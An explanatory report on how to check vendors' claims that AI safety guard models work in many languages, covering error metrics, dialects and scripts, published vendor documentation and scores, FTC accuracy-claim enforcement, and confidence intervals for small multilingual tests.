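# Verifying vendor claims of multilingual coverage for AI safety classifiers

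## Guard models and what a language claim asserts

A guard model is a classifier that labels an AI system's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Vendors also sell guard models as guardrails, content filters or moderation services. Companies place them around chatbots and other products built on large language models, so that a request for bomb-making instructions fails even if the language model would have answered it. Many vendors now state that their guard models work in languages other than English, but the number of languages varies widely. Meta's Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), while the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team gives a figure of 119 languages and dialects. A language claim is a statement of which languages, or how many, a guard model supports.

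These claims are worth checking. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 papers and concluded that developers train their safeguards mostly on English data. They say the assumption that safety learned in English carries over to other languages is largely untested. But a claim must be definite before anyone can test it, and "supports" can mean at least five different things.

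### From text to score to decision

A guard model can screen the user's prompt before it reaches the AI model, or screen the AI model's response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on a guard model made by Astroware AI, states that most production systems now have a guard model in each position. Screening prompts alone is not enough because some harm appears only in the response. The report's example is a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer gives a synthesis route several paragraphs in.

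Judging prompts and judging responses are separate tasks, and a guard model can be good at one and poor at the other. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's first guard model, gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an AI that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The prompt is safe, but the response falls under criminal planning.

The Qwen team used "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" as a training pair so that its guard model would not learn to treat the word "make" as a danger sign. In a guard model of the Llama Guard type, software first puts such a prompt into a template that contains instructions, a list of forbidden categories and the required output format. The guard model, itself a language model, then computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its first output token should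 be either "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" serves as the score. The guard model flags any item that scores above a threshold set by the operator. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the bomb prompt scores 0.98 and the cake prompt scores 0.01. The application refuses the bomb prompt and sends the cake prompt to the AI model, whose response may pass through a second guard model before the user sees it.

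Other designs reach a decision differently. HaloGuard 2.0 produces a probability at every token of the response, and its English version flags the response as soon as the probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two in a row. The main version of Qwen3Guard labels each item safe, controversial or unsafe. The operator in effect sets the threshold by choosing whether to treat "controversial" items as unsafe (strict mode) or let them through (loose mode).

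### Counting the errors

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts through a guard model, of which 100 are harmful, and counts what happens.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remainder, 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful, and since the guard model flagged 125 prompts in all, precision is 80/125, or 64%. F1 combines precision and recall in a harmonic mean:

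F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a scale of 0 to 100, this comes to 71. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a guard model cannot get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them.

Recall and the false positive rate each depend on a single row of the table. Precision and F1 mix the rows, so they change with the share of harmful items in the test. If the test had 9,000 more harmless prompts and both error rates stayed the same, the same guard model would wrongly flag 495 prompts, and precision would drop to 14% and F1 to 24. The effect also appears in real tests. Lenin and colleagues ran the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 on PolyGuardPrompts, a test set from *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) that contains the same conversations in 17 languages. The guard model's miss rate (7.5%) was higher than its false positive rate (6.1%),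 but it made 1,482 wrongful flags and only 360 misses because 16.6% of the responses were harmful.

F1 also doesn't show whether a guard model's errors are mostly false alarms or missed harmful prompts. *SingGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 45 for Llama Guard 3 on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in about 40 languages. The model's precision was 95% and its recall was 29%, so the prompts it flagged were nearly always harmful, but it missed about seven in ten harmful prompts.

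All of these figures hold at one threshold. Lowering the threshold lets the guard model catch more harm but also causes more wrongful flags, and the size of this effect can differ between languages. On RTP-LX, switching the largest Qwen3Guard model from strict to loose mode cut its F1 from 92.1 to 74.8 in English and from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic. The two languages look nearly level in strict mode but are 31.3 points apart in loose mode.

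AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, evaluates a classifier without picking a single threshold. The tester plots precision against recall at every threshold and measures the area under the curve; a perfect classifier gets 1. Inan and colleagues used it to evaluate Llama Guard, partly because the curve helps an operator choose a threshold. They could not compute it for Microsoft's Azure service or for GPT-4, since neither returned a probability.

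AUPRC has a weakness for language claims because it only measures ranking. If every harmful prompt in a language scores 0.4 and every harmless one scores 0.1, the ranking is perfect and AUPRC is 1, but an operator who has left the threshold at 0.5 catches none of the harmful prompts.

### What counts as a language

A lower-resource language has little digital text and few labelled examples for training, regardless of how many people speak it. "Yaya zan dafa shinkafa?" is "How do I cook rice?" in Hausa, a lower-resource language with tens of millions of speakers. *The Zeno's Paradox of `Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) cites work on Quechua, which also has millions of speakers but lacks the resources for good language technology. Researchers disagree about which languages qualify. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of Nigerian languages, classifies over 90% of the world's roughly 7,170 languages as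 low-resource, while *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) criticizes authors for applying the term even to Chinese and Arabic.

*In Data or Invisible* (2026) describes one measure, which compares the amount of annotated text in a language with the number of its Wikipedia articles. It sorts languages into six classes, from "Winners" down to "Left-Behinds". Krasnodębska and colleagues applied it to multilingual safety datasets and found that 89.7% included at least one language from the top class and 7.7% included one from the bottom.

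A single language name can also cover several kinds of text, which a guard model receives as quite different strings of tokens.

Dialects are one source of variation. The rice question is "kayfa atbukh al-aruzz?" in Standard Arabic but closer to "atbukh er-rozz ezzay?" in Cairo, where the question word is different and comes last. *SalamahBench* (2026) therefore evaluates the safety of Arabic language models by dialect, but many papers are less detailed. Krasnodębska and colleagues had to count Brazilian and European Portuguese as one language because not every paper specified which variety it had tested.

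Script is another. Serbian speakers write the same sentence in Cyrillic ("Како да скувам пиринач?") and in Latin letters ("Kako da skuvam pirinač?"). In India the script usually changes with the language. Among the languages in *IndicGuard* (2026), a guard model and dataset for the region, Hindi and Marathi share one script while Bengali, Tamil and Kannada each have another.

People also type languages in Latin letters when the usual script is a different one, which produces romanised text. The Hindi question "चावल कैसे पकाऊँ?" can become "chawal kaise pakaun?" or "chaval kese pakau?", since romanised Hindi has no standard spelling. The romanised versions share no letters with the Devanagari original, so a guard model that handles the original can't rely on shared letters to recognise them.

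Code-switching is the use of two or more languages in one message or sentence. For example, in the Hindi-English sentence "Mujhe rice banana hai, koi easy recipe batao" ("I want to make rice, tell me an easy recipe"), "banana" is the Hindi verb "to make". Support for Hindi and English does not guarantee support for a sentence that mixes them. The multilingual HaloGuard 2.0 covers both languages, but every record in its training data is in a single language, so Lenin and colleagues describe code-switched input as only partly covered.

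### Five meanings of "supported"

When a vendor states that a guard model supports language X, the statement may mean any of the following:

1. The underlying language model had text in X in its pretraining data, the large body of general text from which it first learned.
2. The developers trained the guard model on labelled safe and unsafe examples in X.
3. Somebody tested the guard model in X.
4. The guard model reached a stated score in X.
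5. The guard model performs about as well in X as in English.

Pretraining a model on a language does not give it labelled safety examples in that language, and having them can make a large difference. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, compared guard models built on the same multilingual language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model whose safety labels were all in English averaged an F1 of 64.2 over eight multilingual tests. One trained with translated examples in nine languages averaged 81.7, and further work on the training data raised that to 84.2. Some knowledge did carry over from English, but a vendor's count of pretraining languages may include languages in which its guard model performs like the one with only English labels.

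A vendor can train a guard model on labelled data in a language without publishing test results for that language. Indonesian responses made up 3.4% of Qwen3Guard's training data, or about 40,000 examples. The Qwen team tested the model on Indonesian prompts but published no result for Indonesian responses, because its multilingual response test used the 17 languages of PolyGuard, which do not include Indonesian.

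Some guard models are also tested in languages they weren't trained on. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) trained NVIDIA's newer guard model on 12 languages and report in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that it performed consistently in others, including Vietnamese and Russian. Joshi and colleagues trained their guard model on nine languages and, based on tests, describe it as effectively supporting more than 20. A good test result in an untrained language is better evidence of support than training without testing, though Joshi and colleagues' figures for this are averages that combine trained and untrained languages.

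Testing a model in a language does not show that it performs well in that language. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) lists 133 languages in its benchmarks, including Dzongkha and Manx, but the list shows only that test items exist in those languages. Averages can also hide poor results, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge of their own scores. The multilingual HaloGuard 2.0 averaged an F1 of 83.1 across its 17 languages on PolyGuardPrompts responses, but scored 64.2 in Hindi. A buyer who required at least 70 in every language could not have learned from the list of tested languages or the average that the model failed this requirement.

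Thai passes that bar, with 73.9, and shows the gap between reaching a score and matching English. The English figure was 87.1, and the guard model missed 12.0% of harmful Thai responses against 4.6% of English ones. (These results may be somewhat flattering in every language, since Astroware generated part of the training data from the guard model's own failures on this benchmark.)

Parity with English doesn't guarantee quality either. In the Qwen team's tests on RTP-LX prompts, Llama Guard 3 had similarly poor F1 scores in English (50.0) and Indonesian (50.7), although Indonesian is not one of its eight listed languages. A buyer who wants good and equal protection for English and Indonesian speakers needs both the parity figure and the scores, reported separately for prompts and responses, and for the dialects and scripts people use.

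### Who bears the errors

A guard model can fail in two ways in any language. It can miss harmful text, which hurts the people the text reaches or affects, such as a user in a crisis who gets encouragement towards self-harm, or the targets of abuse that an AI helped somebody write. Attackers benefit from this error. It can also flag harmless text, which hurts the person who asked. Lenin and colleagues mention nurses who ask about overdose thresholds and historians who ask about chemical attacks in the First World War. They also found that an early version of their guard model reacted to phrases like "kill the lights".

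A guard model can both miss more harmful content and wrongly flag more harmless content in the same language. Singh and colleagues warn that their guard model may over-block some communities while under-detecting harm in less represented languages and dialects. HaloGuard 2.0 made both errors more often in Hindi than in English. It missed 22.2% of harmful responses in Hindi, nearly five times the English rate, and wrongly flagged 12.8% of harmless ones, compared with 4.7% in English. An operator could lower the threshold for Hindi to catch more harmful responses, but this would also block more harmless ones.

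## What vendors publish to support their language lists

Vendors describe their language coverage in support lists, product announcements, technical reports and model cards (the fact sheets that come with a downloadable model). Seven products show how much these documents differ. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Google's Model Armor are cloud services. OpenAI offers developers a free online moderation model. Qwen3Guard, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard are models that anyone can download.

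The table covers text only. Some vendors list a language twice if it has two scripts, so the long lists are counts of entries.

| Product | Languages claimed | With guard training data | Tested by the vendor | Scores in these documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails (content filters) | 84 entries in the Standard tier, 3 in the Classic tier | 17 in the Standard tier | All 84 | One pair of figures for 14 languages |
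| Azure AI Content Safety | 107 entries | 8 | 8 | None |
| Model Armor | 9, possibly others | Not stated | 9 | None |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | No list | Not stated | 40 | A chart in 2024; scores by type of harm in 2026 |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 | 13 named, plus an unnamed group | 40 for prompts, 17 for responses | 10 languages for prompts, 9 for responses, averages for the rest |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | See model cards | See model cards | See model cards |
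| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 9, or "over 20" | 9 | More than 20 | One average per benchmark |

Vendors tend to list more languages than they train and test for, and to publish scores for fewer still. Microsoft is the extreme case. Its list has 107 entries, but it trained and tested for only eight languages and publishes no scores.

### What vendors mean by "supported"

*Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives the most precise definitions. AWS calls a language "optimized and supported" if it both tuned and tested the underlying models for that language, and "supported" if it only tested them. The list for the content filters, which screen for harms such as violence and sexual content, has 84 entries, of which 17 are optimized. Eleven of the 17 are European languages. The 17 include Finnish, which has about five million speakers,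 but not Bengali, which has well over 200 million.

For the other 67 entries, AWS claims only that it ran a test. The definition includes no minimum score, so a language in which the filter missed half the harmful prompts would still count as supported.

Microsoft's list is longer but less informative. Microsoft states that it trained and tested its main models on Chinese, English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Japanese and Portuguese, and that they "can work in many other languages, but the quality might vary." A table below this statement has 107 entries, each with a tick under "Supported". If languages listed in more than one script are counted once, the table covers 100 languages. These include Latin, Esperanto and Corsican but not Kannada, which has tens of millions of speakers in southern India.

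The remaining entry is "Unknown language", a label that language-detection software gives to text it can't identify. Microsoft's service detects the language of its input automatically, so the list may just be the labels its detector can return. The entries can't all have been tested individually, because nobody can test a guard model in an unknown language.

Buyers can't reliably compare coverage by list length alone. Microsoft's list is longer than Amazon's, and both include Turkish, but only Amazon states that it tested its filters in Turkish.

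Google's wording is close to Microsoft's. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, Google tested the filters for harmful content and for prompt attacks in nine languages, Microsoft's eight plus Korean. The filters can work in other languages, but again the quality "might vary".

NVIDIA's model card *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3* (2025), for the guard model from Joshi and colleagues' paper, gives both nine and "over 20" as the number of supported languages. The longer list has exactly 20 language codes, including the original nine. NVIDIA at least keeps the two lists separate, so a buyer can see that there were no training examples in Korean or Polish, for example.

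Meta's guide to its guard models, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, describes all three versions of Llama Guard 3 as multilingual for text-only prompts. It names no languages and refers readers to the model cards for performance.

Several vendors also tell customers to run their own tests. AWS "strongly" recommends this for every intended language, and Microsoft advises it "in all cases" on its current product page. The advice is sensible, since a vendor can't know what a bank's or a hospital's users will write. But it leaves the customer to find out whether the guard model works at all in, say, Khmer. Testing that requires labelled harmful and harmless Khmer text, which a small company is less likely to have than the vendor is.

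### Settings that shorten the list

Even an accurate language list may not apply to the product as a customer has set it up. Bedrock Guardrails began with fewer languages, and AWS announced support for Spanish and French in December 2024 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports additional languages* (2024). In June 2025, AWS introduced a Standard tier with a much longer list. AWS's launch notice, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), gave the number as "up to 60 languages", while its blog post about the same launch, *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), gave it as "more than 60".

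According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, the older version of the service became the Classic tier, which is the default and still covers only English, French and Spanish. A guardrail set up before June 2025 and never changed is therefore limited to those three languages. To get the longer list, a customer must choose the Standard tier and accept cross-Region inference, which means AWS may process a request in a different data-centre region from the one the customer picked.

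The list also depends on the type of filter. Besides the content filters, Bedrock offers "denied topics", which block subjects that the customer describes in a sentence or two, such as investment advice. The denied-topics list has 100 entries, 16 more than the list for content filters. The extra entries are:

- eight languages of sub-Saharan Africa: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Somali, Tigrinya, Xhosa and Zulu;
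- Lao, Mongolian, Scottish Gaelic and Sindhi;
- romanised Hindi, Greek, Chinese and Japanese.

Suppose a bank in northern Nigeria uses AWS guardrails and has defined share tips as a denied topic and switched on the violence filter. A customer asks in Hausa which shares to buy. AWS lists Hausa as a supported language for denied topics, so the message is covered. Another customer asks in Hausa how to build a bomb. AWS does not list Hausa for content filters, and it warns that guardrails "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported", so the bank should not rely on the violence filter. It could define bomb-making as another denied topic, but it would have to think of every such harm in advance.

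The same gap affects anyone who types Hindi on an English keyboard. AWS tuned its content filters for Hindi. Their language list includes romanised Russian and Bulgarian, but not romanised Hindi. Other parts of the service cover fewer languages. The personal data filter works in 17, and word filters, which block exact words, cover English, French and Spanish.

Microsoft has similar exceptions. Three features of Azure AI Content Safety work only in English: the check for copyrighted material, the check that an answer matches its source documents, and one type of custom category. Meta's exception is the version of Llama Guard 3 that judges text together with an image. Meta optimized it for English and leaves developers to make sure it is safe to use in other languages.

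The language coverage of Google's Model Armor depends on where the customer keeps its data. Its filters cover languages other than English only if the customer enables multi-language detection. Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* shows that this feature is unavailable to customers who require their data to stay in Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada or Brazil. An earlier version of the page, *Feature availability by region*, stated that in such regions the filters for harmful content and prompt attacks "support English only".

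Google tested these filters in nine languages, including Japanese, but a company that must keep its data in Japan can't use them in Japanese. A company that must keep its data in South Korea can't use them at all, because only the filter for personal data is available there under that requirement. Since August 2026, customers have been able to drop the requirement for data that Google is processing or transmitting, which restores the missing features. A hospital or bank that is legally required to keep data in the country may not have that choice.

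Model Armor's handling of language has also changed. Until February 2026, a customer could state the language of a message, and Model Armor compared this with the language it detected. If the two differed, it skipped the request. Romanised or code-switched text could easily cause such a mismatch, so the text that was hardest to classify may also have been the most likely to go unscreened. Model Armor now uses the language the customer states. In March 2026 Google reported an improvement to "the translation process" for non-English requests, which implies that the service handles other languages partly through translation. If so, its accuracy in a language depends partly on the quality of the translation.

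### How much training data the vendors had

Most vendors publish little about the languages in their training data. AWS names the languages it tuned its models for but gives no quantities. OpenAI describes its sources as public data, data from partners and real traffic with identifying details removed, but doesn't break them down by language.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is more open. The Qwen team trained the main version of Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million examples and published each language's share:

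| Language | Share of training data (%) |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 26.6 |
| English | 21.9 |
| Korean | 9.9 |
| Indonesian | 5.4 |
| Russian | 5.4 |
| Japanese | 4.8 |
| Arabic | 4.7 |
| German | 3.0 |
| French | 3.0 |
| Spanish | 2.7 |
| Portuguese | 2.7 |
| Italian | 2.7 |
| Thai | 2.5 |
| All others | 5.6 |

Chinese and English make up almost half of the examples. The 13 named languages account for about 94%, which leaves roughly 67,000 examples for the other 106 of the 119 claimed languages. If the Qwen team had spread these evenly, each language would have about 630, compared with 30,000 for Thai.

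The real distribution is probably less even. Multilingual safety data is scarce, so the team used its own translation model to put its original examples into 15 additional languages. It checked the translations with software that detects mixed languages, a language model as judge, and manual review of a random sample. If the originals were in Chinese and English, the training data covers about 17 languages, and about a hundred of the claimed 119 have no guard training data.

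The team doesn't list the 119 languages. It credits the model's performance in languages with little training data to Qwen3, the general language model on which it built the guard model. The 119 therefore looks like a count of the languages that Qwen3 covers, which is the weakest meaning of "supported".

All nine languages on NVIDIA's list have training examples, but NVIDIA made them without new human annotation. It translated English examples from an earlier dataset, kept the originals, and added text generated by two language models and labelled by a third. Translated examples can work well, as Joshi and colleagues found with this guard model, but they carry over situations and phrasing from English.

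### What the published scores show

AWS publishes one result for languages other than English. In its own tests, the Standard tier had a recall of over 78% and a balanced accuracy of over 88% for "the most common 14 languages". Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful items that the filter flags and the share of harmless items that it lets through.

balanced accuracy = ½ × (recall + 1 − false positive rate)

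A recall of 78% and a balanced accuracy of 88% give a false positive rate of about 2%, so the filter rarely blocked harmless text but missed up to 22% of the harmful items. AWS picked the tested languages because they are common.

The wording could mean that each of the 14 languages passed 78% or that only the average did. If it was the average, thirteen languages could have 81% recall and the other 40%. AWS doesn't name the 14 languages, describe the test data or give any figure for the other entries on its list. It also reports that recall was 33–49% better than competing products' in "different language evaluations", but doesn't name the competitors.

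OpenAI's best-known figure is a 42% improvement by its current moderation model over the previous one on an internal test of 40 languages. OpenAI published the figure in a blog post, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, when it released the model in September 2024.

A relative gain doesn't show how well a model performs. A score that rises by 42% may go from 0.30 to 0.43 or from 0.60 to 0.85, and a buyer would want only the second model. The largest gains in the post were in Telugu (6.4 times), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). If OpenAI measured them in AUPRC, the metric in the post's chart, the old model's Telugu score was at most 0.16, because AUPRC can't exceed 1. The new model's score is less certain, since it might have risen from 0.15 to 0.96 or from 0.05 to 0.32.

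Two other statements in the post are more informative. The new model improved in 98% of the languages, which must mean 39 of the 40 tested, so it stayed the same or got worse in one unnamed language. In ten languages, including English, Vietnamese and Indonesian, it scored higher than the old model had in English. This suggests that in the other 30 it was still below the old model's English score. The post's chart shows AUPRC levels for both models, but AUPRC measures ranking, so a developer cannot use it to work out what share of harmful Telugu text the service flags at its default threshold.

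In June 2026 OpenAI published *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), a fact sheet about the same model. It gives an AUPRC for each of 13 types of harm, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but none for any language. Its only sentence about languages states that the model "improved accuracy across forty languages compared to the previous model," and omits the exception from 2024. The evaluations also date from September 2024, so the document adds nothing new about the model's performance outside English.

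The Qwen team published far more than AWS or OpenAI, and its numbers allow a direct check on the claim that Qwen3Guard's coverage of 119 languages ensures "robust performance". It tested prompts in 40 languages with RTP-LX, reporting separate scores for ten of them and an average for the other 30. It makes the claim for two versions of the guard model, each in three sizes. The main version judges a complete prompt or response, while the streaming version judges a response token by token as the AI writes it. The table compares F1 scores in English with the average for the 30 languages. (The sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.)

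| Model | English, strict | 30 others, strict | Gap | English, loose | 30 others, loose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, 8B | 92.1 | 83.9 | 8.2 | 74.8 | 43.9 | 30.9 |
| Main, 4B | 91.6 | 79.8 | 11.8 | 73.8 | 40.7 | 33.1 |
| Main, 0.6B | 90.2 | 72.2 | 18.0 | 73.9 | 37.5 | 36.4 |
| Streaming, 8B | 92.6 | 81.9 | 10.7 | 70.1 | 52.0 | 18.1 |
| Streaming, 4B | 92.9 | 79.6 | 13.3 | 69.0 | 39.4 | 29.6 |
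| Streaming, 0.6B | 91.1 | 61.5 | 29.6 | 71.3 | 31.1 | 40.2 |

In strict mode all six models score between 90 and 93 in English, so an operator who tested only in English might well choose the smallest and cheapest. That would be a poor choice for the other 30 languages, where the average score falls from 83.9 with the best model to 61.5 with the worst. The Qwen team nevertheless claims that all six support the same 119 languages.

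The losses in loose mode must come from missed harmful prompts, because switching from strict to loose only removes flags. If every remaining flag were correct, an F1 of 74.8 would mean that the largest main model caught about 60% of harmful English prompts, and an F1 of 43.9 would mean it caught roughly 28% in the other languages. Part of the drop may reflect disagreement over what counts as harmful, since the "controversial" label is meant for borderline cases. But the same policy applied to every language, and the loss was much larger outside English.

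An operator may have good reasons to choose loose mode. On ToxicChat, an English test set, the largest main model scored 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. But an operator who chose loose mode for that reason would also get the 31-point language gap. The Qwen team's headline averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, which gives 90.0 for English prompts. An operator has to pick one mode in advance, and either mode alone averages about 86.

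Languages with more training data did not always score higher. Indonesian has the fourth-largest share of the training data, but the largest main model scored only 75.3 in Indonesian, below the average for the 30 languages that mostly had little or no data. The strongest competing guard model in the same test also did poorly in Indonesian, so the Indonesian test items may be harder or labeled differently.

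The results for responses are better. On PolyGuard's response test, which covers 17 languages, the largest main model's average across eight languages that the team grouped together was less than two points below its English score. This is good evidence of near-equal performance on that test. But most of the 17 languages also appear by name in the training data, and the test can't support a claim about a hundred others. The Qwen team also lists PolyGuard's prompts as a test set, but its report gives prompt results in these languages only for RTP-LX.

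The team warns that the streaming version may make more errors in low-resource languages, that the guard model may flag text from some linguistic groups too often, and that its judgments may not fit local laws and norms.

NVIDIA's model card gives one average for each of six multilingual benchmarks, ranging from 67.0 on XSafety to 96.8 on Aya Red-teaming. A vendor that published only one of these results could make the same guard model look nearly perfect or mediocre, depending on the test. The averages also don't show how the model performs in any single language, such as Thai.

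A score also applies only to the version of a guard model that was tested, and a newer version can do worse in some languages. In the Qwen team's tests on PolyGuard responses, Llama Guard 4 scored 3 points lower than Llama Guard 3 in English and 16 points lower in Arabic. People who download a model can keep the version they tested, but users of a cloud service often can't. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* states that AWS periodically updates the underlying models and applies the updates automatically. Google lets customers choose a version of its filters but retires old ones. It made a fourth version available in September 2026, but its release note about nine tested languages dates from June 2025, and none of the later notes mentions tests by language.

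### Accuracy claims in advertising law

A vendor that overstates its accuracy can face legal action. The clearest recent US example involves a different kind of text classifier, Workado's AI Content Detector, which was supposed to distinguish human writing from AI writing. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, announced a settlement over Workado's claim that the detector was 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53%, little better than a coin toss if half of the texts are human.

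The gap has a cause familiar from guard models, which is that the vendor trains on a narrow range of text and makes a claim about a wide one. The FTC alleged that the model behind Workado's detector was trained only for academic writing, although Workado had claimed accuracy "across all types of text", according to the official summary in the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged that this violated section 5(a) of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. A guard model has the same mismatch if its vendor lists a hundred languages but gave it safety training in only a dozen.

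The FTC approved its final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The FTC says Workado may not advertise the accuracy of its detection products unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" that they are as accurate as claimed. Goodman and Metrey (2025) explain in *Hudson Cook Enforcement Alert* that the order also requires Workado to notify customers.

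The order binds only Workado, and since the company settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The order also concerned a number that somebody could test and refute. Among the language claims, AWS's recall of over 78% is the closest to such a number. A tick next to "Hausa" on Microsoft's list would be much harder to challenge, because Microsoft gives no accuracy figure for it and warns that quality might vary. Under AWS's definition, "supported" means only that AWS ran a test, whatever the result. A vendor that publishes a score for each language faces more legal risk than one that publishes only a list, which may be one reason lists are so much more common.

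Another law firm's analysis, Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), says the FTC's evidence standards for AI performance claims are still developing but will probably require information about how the vendor trained and tested the model. For a language claim, that information would have to cover each language on the list.

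## What a test must show to confirm a claim

Most language claims in vendor documents are too vague to test. A tester has to restate each claim so that it could turn out false, then collect enough correctly labelled items to check it.

### Restating the claim

Suppose a bank in Istanbul is considering a guard model whose vendor lists Turkish. The bank could restate the claim like this: on Turkish prompts of the kind its customers write, judged by the bank's content policy, the guard model at its default threshold flags at least 85% of harmful prompts and at most 5% of harmless ones. For any language L, the claim has the form

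recall in L ≥ r, and false positive rate in L ≤ f

A claim of parity with English has a margin, m, in place of a minimum:

recall in English − recall in L ≤ m

The bank can require both, and can set a similar margin for false positives. The right values of r, f and m depend on how serious each kind of error is, so no statistical rule can set them. To get higher recall, a service for people in crisis might accept more false positives than a recipe app would. The bank should choose the values before it sees any results. Otherwise it may fit the threshold to the result, for example by settling on 80% because the guard model scored 81%.

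The claim has to specify a content policy because benchmarks differ in what they label harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the example of WildGuard, an openly available guard model that matches the labels of one English benchmark well but flags too much by the labels of another. If a tester compares an English score from one benchmark with a Turkish score from another, some of the gap may come from the benchmarks' different policies.

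### How much a small test can prove

If a guard model flags 90 of 100 harmful Turkish prompts, its recall on those prompts is 90%, but another 100 prompts would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true recall in 95% of many repeated tests.

The textbook 95% confidence interval for a share p measured on n items is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It works well for large tests, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for evaluating language models. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that it fails on small ones. In that paper's simulations with 100 items, the intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. If a guard model flags 20 out of 20 harmful prompts, the formula gives an interval of zero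 width, which wrongly implies that 20 prompts are enough to prove perfect recall.

Tests of a single language are often small, so the Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, is the safer choice. With z = 1.96, it runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A claim is confirmed if the whole interval lies on the right side of the limit and refuted if the whole interval lies on the wrong side. If the limit falls inside the interval, the test has not settled the matter. For a claimed recall of at least 85%, the results could look like this:

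| Harmful items | Flagged | Recall | 95% Wilson interval | Recall of at least 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% | Undecided |
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 83% to 94% | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 88% to 92% | Confirmed |
| 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 77% to 82% | Refuted |

The same applies to false positives. If a classifier wrongly flags 3 of 100 harmless prompts, the confidence interval for its false positive rate is about 1% to 8%, so the test can't show whether the rate is below a 5% limit. If it wrongly flags 30 of 1,000, the interval is about 2% to 4%, which confirms that the rate is below the limit.

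Some published test sets are too small to confirm a vendor's claim. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, has 39 test entries in Nyanja, a language of Malawi. If a guard model classified 35 of them correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 76% to 96%.

F1 isn't a simple proportion, so its confidence interval has to be calculated differently. Bowyer and colleagues simulate thousands of plausible versions of the four counts (hits, misses, wrongful flags and correct passes), calculate F1 for each, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For a guard model with 80 hits, 20 misses and 45 wrongful flags, F1 is 71 and the interval is about 64 to 77, so a rival with an F1 of 74 on a test of the same size may be no better.

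The formulas also assume that the items are independent, and in multilingual tests they often aren't. Miller looked at MGSM, which contains 250 school mathematics problems in several languages, for a total of 2,500 items. A model that fails a problem in one language is likely to fail it in others. After Miller allowed for this, the uncertainty in the overall score was 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 items gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. A vendor that translates 100 English prompts into 40 languages likewise has 4,000 items but only 100 different situations.

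Templates cause the same problem within a language. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five moderation systems on hate speech in 11 languages. Each language had about 140 examples of implicit hate (hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults), but test writers had produced them from only about 20 templates, and this small number limited the precision of the results.

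A confidence interval also depends on which kind of accuracy the tester is estimating. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication by the US standards agency, distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is wider because it allows for chance in which questions the test included. A language claim is about prompts that users haven't written yet, so it needs the wider interval. Even that interval can't correct for test items that don't resemble what users write.

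### Comparing a language with English

The most precise way to test parity is to run the same items in both languages and compare the results pair by pair. Suppose a tester has 1,000 harmful prompts in English and in L:

| | Flagged in L | Missed in L |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in English | 850 | 80 |
| Missed in English | 20 | 50 |

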